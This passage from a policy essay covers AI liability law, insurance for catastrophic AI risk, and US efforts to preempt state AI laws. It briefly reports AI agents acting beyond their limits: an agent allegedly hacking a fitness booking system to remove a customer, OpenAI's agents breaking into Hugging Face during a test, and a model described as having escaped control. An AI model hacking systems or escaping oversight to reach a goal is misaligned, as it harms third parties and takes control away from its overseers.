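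Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If it opens proceedings, it must let the companies see the file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic fewer such protections in June. A fine would probably lead to a challenge in the EU's courts, which would have to decide whether the exemption for testing still protects a developer after its model has escaped.

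## Liability and insurance

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can sue for damages without waiting for a regulator. By October 2026, senior figures around President Trump favoured leaving AI safety largely to such lawsuits. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But American courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide the blame between the developer and the user.

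### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). That customer could try three kinds of claim against the agent's developer.

The most familiar claim is negligence. The customer would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury the law recognises. Under product liability, they could argue that the agent was defective or came with inadequate warnings. That works only if an AI system counts as a product, which courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, the court accepted that the app could be a product and let the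 claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains.

Under strict liability, the customer would only have to prove that the agent caused the harm. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can do great damage even when people are careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

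### Why damages might work better than technical rules

Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for strangers. If a developer has to pay for the harm, it will treat those risks as its own cost.

Liability lets developers judge which safeguards are worth buying, which is an advantage in a field without agreed safety tests. Suppose a new safeguard costs $5 million. If it would prevent $20 million of expected harm, a developer that expects to pay for that harm will buy it, even if no regulator has heard of it. If it would prevent only $2 million of harm, the developer will spend the money on something better. A regulator would have to learn both the cost and the harm prevented, probably from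 the developer, before it could write a sensible rule.

Negligence gives developers a weaker incentive to reduce risk than strict liability does, because a developer that takes the precautions a court expects pays nothing for any harm that still occurs. It therefore has little reason to invent better precautions or to hold back a model that is dangerous even with the expected ones. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for dangerous capabilities, since it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew about them. However, a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it has to pay for all of the harm, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

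Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. The larger the possible disaster, the stronger their position looks.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is $10 million. A $40 million precaution that halved the risk would save society $50 million in expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

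The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Even so, it might be unable to pay for a $100 billion disaster, because much of a company's valuation rests on future profits, which such a disaster would damage. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left, and shareholders would not have to cover the shortfall, because they cannot lose more than they invested.

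Liability gives developers no incentive to prevent an AI system from killing everyone, because nobody would be left to sue them. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

### Proving that the model made a difference

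Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to prove causation. This is hard when even the developer may not understand why a model produced an output. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Mark Geistfeld, who leads an American Law Institute project on AI liability, compares the difficulty to that of lawsuits over medicines and toxic chemicals, which often depend on probabilities.

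Suppose terrorists use a model while making a pathogen, and the best evidence is that such groups succeed 10% of the time without the model and 24% of the time with it. Of every 24 successes, 14 (58%) would not have happened without the model, so a court could find it more likely than not that a given attack would have failed without it. If the model raised the success rate only to 18%, the share would be 8 out of 18, or 44%, and the victims could lose. The developer might then pay nothing for any of these attacks, even though nearly half of them would not have succeeded without its model.

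A court may also decide that a criminal's choice to misuse a model relieves the developer of responsibility. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in 2023 that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. One test is a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial in favour of such suits, reports her claim that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

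### Weil's answer

Weil thinks current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for victims' losses. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the framework he presented at Harvard in February 2026 combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

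In the $100 billion example, the law might require the developer to insure $40 billion of harm beyond the $10 billion it can pay itself. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, a fair premium would be $40 million, raising the developer's expected costs from $10 million to $50 million. If the insurer offered a discount for better precautions, the developer would have a reason to take them before any accident.

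That leaves $50 million of expected harm that nobody is paying for. Weil proposes recovering it through punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, a punitive award of $5 billion after each one would add $50 million to the developer's expected costs, covering the full $100 million of expected harm.

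This works only if near misses are fairly common. If they were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $50 billion, which the company could not pay. If the company has $10 billion, near misses must be at least five times as likely as the catastrophe, and more than that because the same money must cover the victims' actual losses. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the two sides' experts might differ a hundredfold. Finally, if the near miss did $50 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 100 times the victims' losses, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the losses will rarely be constitutional.

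Weil has also conceded, in an online reply, that companies might prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid small, visible break-ins without removing whatever would make them dangerous on a larger scale. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only if the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right restriction, but to apply it, a court would need to know quite a lot about how AI systems fail.

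The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even without proof of a defect. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model "acted on its own". According to the bill's findings, such harm can be too large for any victim or downstream business to absorb or insure. It may also be too large for the developer, and strict liability alone doesn't solve that problem.

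### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers normally base premiums on past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. If experts put the chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a fair premium for the $40 billion of cover could be anywhere from $4 million to $400 million. An insurer would probably charge towards the top of that range or refuse to sell the policy. If the law made insurance compulsory and every insurer refused, nobody could release the model. Private insurers would in effect run a licensing system, with no better tests than a government agency would have.

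Nuclear power offers a partial precedent, which a panel in Washington discussed in October (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents. They offered $60 million of cover per plant, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped the industry's liability at the sum of the two. Later amendments largely replaced the government's share with a pool that all reactor operators pay into after a serious accident. So insurers can sell some cover without a loss history, but someone else has to cover the rest. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety. A liability cap would bring back the limited-assets problem, because no company would pay for harm above the cap.

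Insurers have mostly been cautious. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the loss in the example. The following month the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

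A main worry for insurers is that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. They can handle a big loss at one company if the others are unaffected, but many companies now rely on the same few models. Munich Re, its subsidiary HSB and the start-up Armilla sell specialist AI cover, but it suits ordinary failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, better than catastrophes.

The exclusions could leave business customers uninsured for losses that their contracts with AI providers also shift to them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured stranger can still sue the developer under such a contract, but the contract can shift the cost to a customer that cannot inspect or repair the model. This defeats the purpose of putting liability on whoever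 knows most about the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, on product liability, would void terms like these.

### Who would pay under the main proposals

Most of the legislative proposals are more modest than Weil's, and two would protect developers from some suits.

| Proposal | Who pays | For what | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022, withdrawn) | The provider or user at fault | Harm that national law already compensates | Fault, and that the AI's output did the damage; a court could presume that the fault led to the output |
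| AI LEAD Act (US, 2025) | The developer, and sometimes the business using the system | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, distress | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| RISE Act (US, 2025) | The professional who used the AI, if the developer qualifies for immunity | Errors in professional services | The usual rules for professional mistakes |
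| Dean Ball's plan (2025) | The customer who misused the model, if the developer is certified | Misuse by customers | Certification blocks the claim against the developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US, 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | For developers, that they knew or had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards; for operators, recklessness |
| CLAIM Act (US, 2026 draft) | Developers | Harm their agents do to third parties | Intended to make suits easier than they are now |

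The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have done the most to help victims prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and victims would not always have had to show how a company's carelessness produced a particular output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026, but a claimant still has to show a defect.

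Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people bring product liability claims over AI systems. Individuals, groups of victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue in federal court (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). States could keep stronger protections that follow the same principles (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The Act would settle whether AI is a product, which would help victims of faulty chatbots, but it would do little about a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

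### Suits over rogue agents

The 2026 bills respond to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional unauthorised access, and Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove when a company didn't know what its agent was doing. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would fill this gap by making developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking they had reason to expect, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

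OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so under this bill it could hardly have claimed that it didn't know about those skills. The dispute would have been over whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is the same open question as in SB 1047. Murphy said that executives who develop AI irresponsibly should face prison. Criminal penalties are one traditional way to deal with a company's limited assets, because an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay damages. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the victims of a pathogen.

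Representative Lori Trahan released her CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October. Wu (2026) wrote in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the CLAIM Act and Hawley and Murphy's bill were both still on the agenda for the new Congress in November, though Hawley and Murphy would have to reintroduce theirs.

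Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing law. He wants the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would impose something close to a licensing condition on a single developer.

### Trading protection from suits for better conduct

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect a developer from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional makes an error while using its product. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card (a document describing the model) and key design specifications, PYMNTS reported. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Doctors can reasonably be expected to check a diagnosis, but a published specification won't always let them spot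 a hidden flaw. The bill has little bearing on catastrophes, because it covers errors by licensed professionals and not, for example, misuse by terrorists.

Ball's plan is more relevant to frontier AI. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met their standards. Taking part would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from suits over its customers' misuse. Developers would know in advance what the law required, instead of learning it from a jury after an accident. But if a certifier's standard were too weak, a developer could meet it and people harmed by the misuse would still lose their claim against the developer. For the harms the protection covers, developers would also lose the main incentive that Weil's proposal gives them, which is to keep looking for precautions that nobody has required yet.

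Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) suggests studying how to combine ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for good governance, and no-fault compensation funds. A fund could pay the victims of a certified developer's model without a trial, but it would need enough money. Ball's plan also needs a credible threat of liability. If victims can rarely prove causation and bankruptcy limits what they can collect, developers have little to gain from immunity and so little reason to seek certification.

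## The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

By the end of 2025, California and New York had laws on frontier AI and Congress had passed none. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, at first without any federal law to replace them.

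### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have passed such laws, but were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Beyond frontier models, the clause would also have covered state rules on software used in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The House passed the package in May by 215 votes to 214.

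The Senate was using a procedure called reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but is only for budget measures. A ban on state AI laws is not obviously a budget measure, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, linked it to a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. He tightened the link after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised concerns. His text added $500 million to the programme, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that states that kept enforcing their AI laws would probably have risked their share of the programme's full $42.5 billion.

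Cruz then negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June they agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn decided that the exemptions were too weak and withdrew from the deal the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

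### The case for one national rule

Companies that sell the same AI product everywhere don't want to adapt it to 50 sets of rules. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), an analysis by a technology trade association, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws already conflict, requiring companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect to do so. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but small ones may leave a state instead.

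These costs are real, but the number of laws doesn't measure them, because many laws are compatible. A frontier developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's usual 15-day deadline, although it may still have to fill in two forms and interpret two definitions of an incident.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. The smaller part of that, $39 billion, comes from cheaper consultants, accountants and other professional contractors. The government is expected to spend $1.3 trillion on them over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20%, and it multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. It offers no evidence for the 20%. The calculation is also correct only if the 20% means that 20 more workers in every 100 start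 using AI. If 40 in every 100 already used it and that number rose by 20%, only eight more would start, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate has a more serious problem. CCIA starts with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. The government usually collects 17.3% of GDP in tax, which would be $114 billion of that gain. Adding the smaller amounts for earlier years gives $561 billion. But CCIA attributes the whole projected effect of AI to preemption, which amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if states kept their laws. Penn Wharton published its projection in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, so there is little reason to think the projection depended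 on one. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra tax would be about $56 billion.

CCIA had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion in May 2025, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025). The same economist wrote both analyses, and the total more than doubled in six months mainly because he used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The estimate also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which apply to a few developers and would do little to stop other businesses from using AI.

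The argument for national rules is stronger for frontier models. A model developed in California is sold in every state, so California's legislature in effect sets safety policy for people who cannot vote for it. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a prominent opponent of broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

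### Why opponents feared having no law at all

In 2025, no federal standard existed to replace the state ones. The moratorium would have left general laws in force, such as those against fraud, but no special duties on frontier developers would have remained. California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035, which is close to a permanent exemption for a technology that changes every few months.

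The opposition came from both parties. In a letter to the Senate, California House Democrats defended state laws that require transparency about training data and about the use of AI to communicate with patients. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, makes a conservative case against the clause. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. Later federal bills lend this some support, since they borrowed heavily from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

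Supporters of preemption have since asked for a shorter ban. In a coalition letter that the R Street Institute published in January 2026, they urged Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework. A temporary ban weakens the pressure to finish that framework, because companies facing no state laws have much less reason to accept a federal one than companies facing several.

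### Pressure without a new federal law

After the Senate vote, the White House tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter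 truthful answers.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and this order does not purport to. To block a state law, the task force must persuade a court that the law is already invalid. One argument the order suggests is that some states unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond their borders. That argument looks difficult to win against a law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though almost all the farms it affected were in other states.

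No court had ruled on the task force's theories by the end of November 2026. The best chance of a ruling had been in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced that law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

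In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a state AI bill. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and with revenue of at least $500 million a year to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but Utah's legislature is Republican and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with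 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use them. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal duties for large frontier developers, so opponents could no longer complain that no rules would be in force. They objected instead that states could not go further than Congress. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

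It was also unclear which laws the freeze covered. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws, while the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said only that it could. They might disagree because some requirements, such as incident reporting, are hard to classify. A duty to report that a model on sale to the public has escaped its developer's control could count as regulating development, because it falls on the developer, or as regulating what happens after deployment. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

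### Ceilings and floors

Suppose federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a state requires a report within 24 because an escaped AI agent could do a lot of damage in three days. The state's deadline is void if the federal law is a ceiling, but the developer has to meet both deadlines if it is a floor. If Congress left preemption out of the law, courts would normally strike down a state rule only if a company could not obey both laws or if the state rule obstructed the purpose of the federal one.

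| State's deadline | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | No preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Void | Stands | Probably stands |
| 72 hours | Void | Unclear, because it is neither stronger nor weaker | Probably stands |
| 15 days | Void | Void | Probably stands, but adds little |

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would limit state AI laws with no expiry date. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, so a state's 24-hour rule would be void. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own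 purchases. HB 286 would therefore have lost its requirements for safety plans and incident reports but probably kept its requirement for child protection plans.

A *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) from July names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Those states could argue from the word "new" that obligations they had already imposed would survive, but the ban on enforcing as well as adopting laws suggests they would not.

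The drafting has a larger gap. The bill's federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a start-up's small model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the FRONTIER Act would not require the start-up to report anything and would prevent states from requiring it to. For models below the threshold, the bill therefore has the same problem as the moratorium.

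Section 9 doesn't clearly stop a state from regulating safety more directly, however. A duty to take reasonable care before releasing a model, like the one in SB 1047, is not in itself a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state might therefore be able to forbid a dangerous release but not to require the reports that would reveal the danger. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and a developer would certainly dispute this reading.

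### Who decides which law is "more protective"

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. It would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

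A federal floor would help people in states that have no frontier law, but it would offer the industry very little. It would remove only the weaker state laws, which are the easiest to comply with, and companies would still have to watch 50 legislatures for stronger ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the ordinary rules. Companies would then have close to a single standard at first, though states could add to it as the technology changed.

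Published accounts of Trahan's revision don't identify who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Courts will decide unless the final text assigns the decision to someone else. A developer could sue to block a state law, or wait for the state to sue and argue in its defence that the law is preempted. Either way, a judge would have to compare the state and federal laws, and many comparisons would be harder than that between a 24-hour deadline and a 72-hour one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that kill someone, which would be stricter on timing but looser on coverage. The judge might reach opposite answers depending on whether they compared the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. A shorter deadline may not even be more protective if developers meet it by sending reports before they understand what happened.

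Congress could instead let an agency decide, as it did in a 1999 law on financial privacy. The natural choice would be the new Commerce Department official whom the FRONTIER Act puts in charge of AI security. A decision from one office would be quicker and more consistent than rulings from courts around the country. But that official would work for the president, and Trump told the Commerce Department to draw up the list of onerous state laws.

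## Why no design was agreed by mid-2025

On 1 July 2025, the day the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, the United States, Britain and the EU had no law in force that specifically required developers to manage catastrophic risks from frontier models. President Trump had revoked the executive order that required American developers to report to the government, and companies' promises to test their models and write safety plans were voluntary. California had passed a law on disclosing training data, but state rules on catastrophic risk existed only as bills in California and a few other states, such as New York and Illinois. The EU had adopted the AI Act, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another month, and the Code of Practice was unfinished. China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, but a broader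 AI law existed only in draft.

Britain relied on its AI Security Institute, which studies models but has no power to regulate them. The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell) said that a draft might exist within a few months. None had appeared by July, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

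Casper and colleagues also checked seven jurisdictions against 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models and reporting incidents. The EU had fully adopted nine and China three. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government AI institute. The EU's count slightly overstates its progress because it includes duties that had not yet taken effect. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have done.

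### Five proposals and what they took for granted

Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, tried to find out where the main American proposals really disagreed. Their study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), came out in November 2025, but they drafted it before SB 53 was proposed. They compared five proposals:

- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk, from October 2023
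- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, published in August 2023 by the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and EPIC
- Anderljung and colleagues' white paper
- SB 1047
- a framework by four US senators, from April 2024, under which an oversight body would license frontier models according to how far they might help someone make weapons of mass destruction

For each proposal, they asked why to govern, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then identified the assumptions needed for the answers to fit together. A plan that relies on outside auditors, for example, assumes that such auditors exist and can get access to the models. They counted an assumption as shared if at least two proposals made it.

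All five proposals assumed that safety frameworks or standards were necessary, and that developers, users and governments had to share information. Four assumed that tracking risks before they cause harm would be effective. Preventing the theft of models, watermarking their output, tracing harms back to an AI system and monitoring who buys computing power each appeared in only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Only SB 1047 assumed that a developer could completely shut down a model.

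The study probably overstates the disagreement a little, because it recorded a blank whenever a proposal didn't mention a technique. The white paper and the civil society groups did not address whether developers can prevent theft. As Mina Narayanan and colleagues point out, the question may have seemed unimportant, or important but a long way off.

The assumptions the proposals shared are more worrying, because legislators could have agreed on one of these designs and still found nobody able to carry it out. Four of the five assumed that government had the staff for technical work such as setting standards, and four assumed that a working auditing industry existed. CSET's researchers doubted both, citing a shortage of technical talent in the United States, poorly defined audit standards and auditors who lacked independence.

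Proposals motivated by a fear of catastrophe also differed in design. The white paper and SB 1047 were both meant to prevent severe harm, but the white paper proposed licences, while SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that sell computing power. The proposals also included so little detail about the order in which to introduce their measures that the study left out when to govern.

### How likely and how near a catastrophe is

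In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly and under human control. They argued that a new AI method has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it and people reorganise their work around it. They cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

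Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's benefits and risks came mainly from its deployment, so they worried less than others did about fast progress in the laboratory. They wanted governments to reduce uncertainty and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

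*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from nearly the opposite premises. It treats as a real possibility that AI will be as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years. It also holds that governments need years to build the capacity to deal with such a technology, so they can't wait until it exists. The experts whose views Bommasani and colleagues summarised in June 2025 were even further apart. Some thought societal-scale harm was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

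The evidence about slow adoption is fairly good, but it has little bearing on misuse, because a terrorist doesn't have to retrain a staff before benefiting from a model, as a hospital does. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The paper was a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about risks. They wrote that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They would help defenders by screening orders for synthetic biology, paying people to find software flaws, and testing the defences of hospitals and power grids. They think restricting the release of models would help for only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up.

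A few months might be useful if defenders use them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that early government testing could help them do so. Their claim that risks come mainly from deployment looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But their warning about government power has held up. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause it and bypasses the normal process of government. The suspension of Fable 5, a month after they published their essay, did all three.

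People can also reach the same policy from opposite forecasts. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. But it also says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, made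 the milder argument that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

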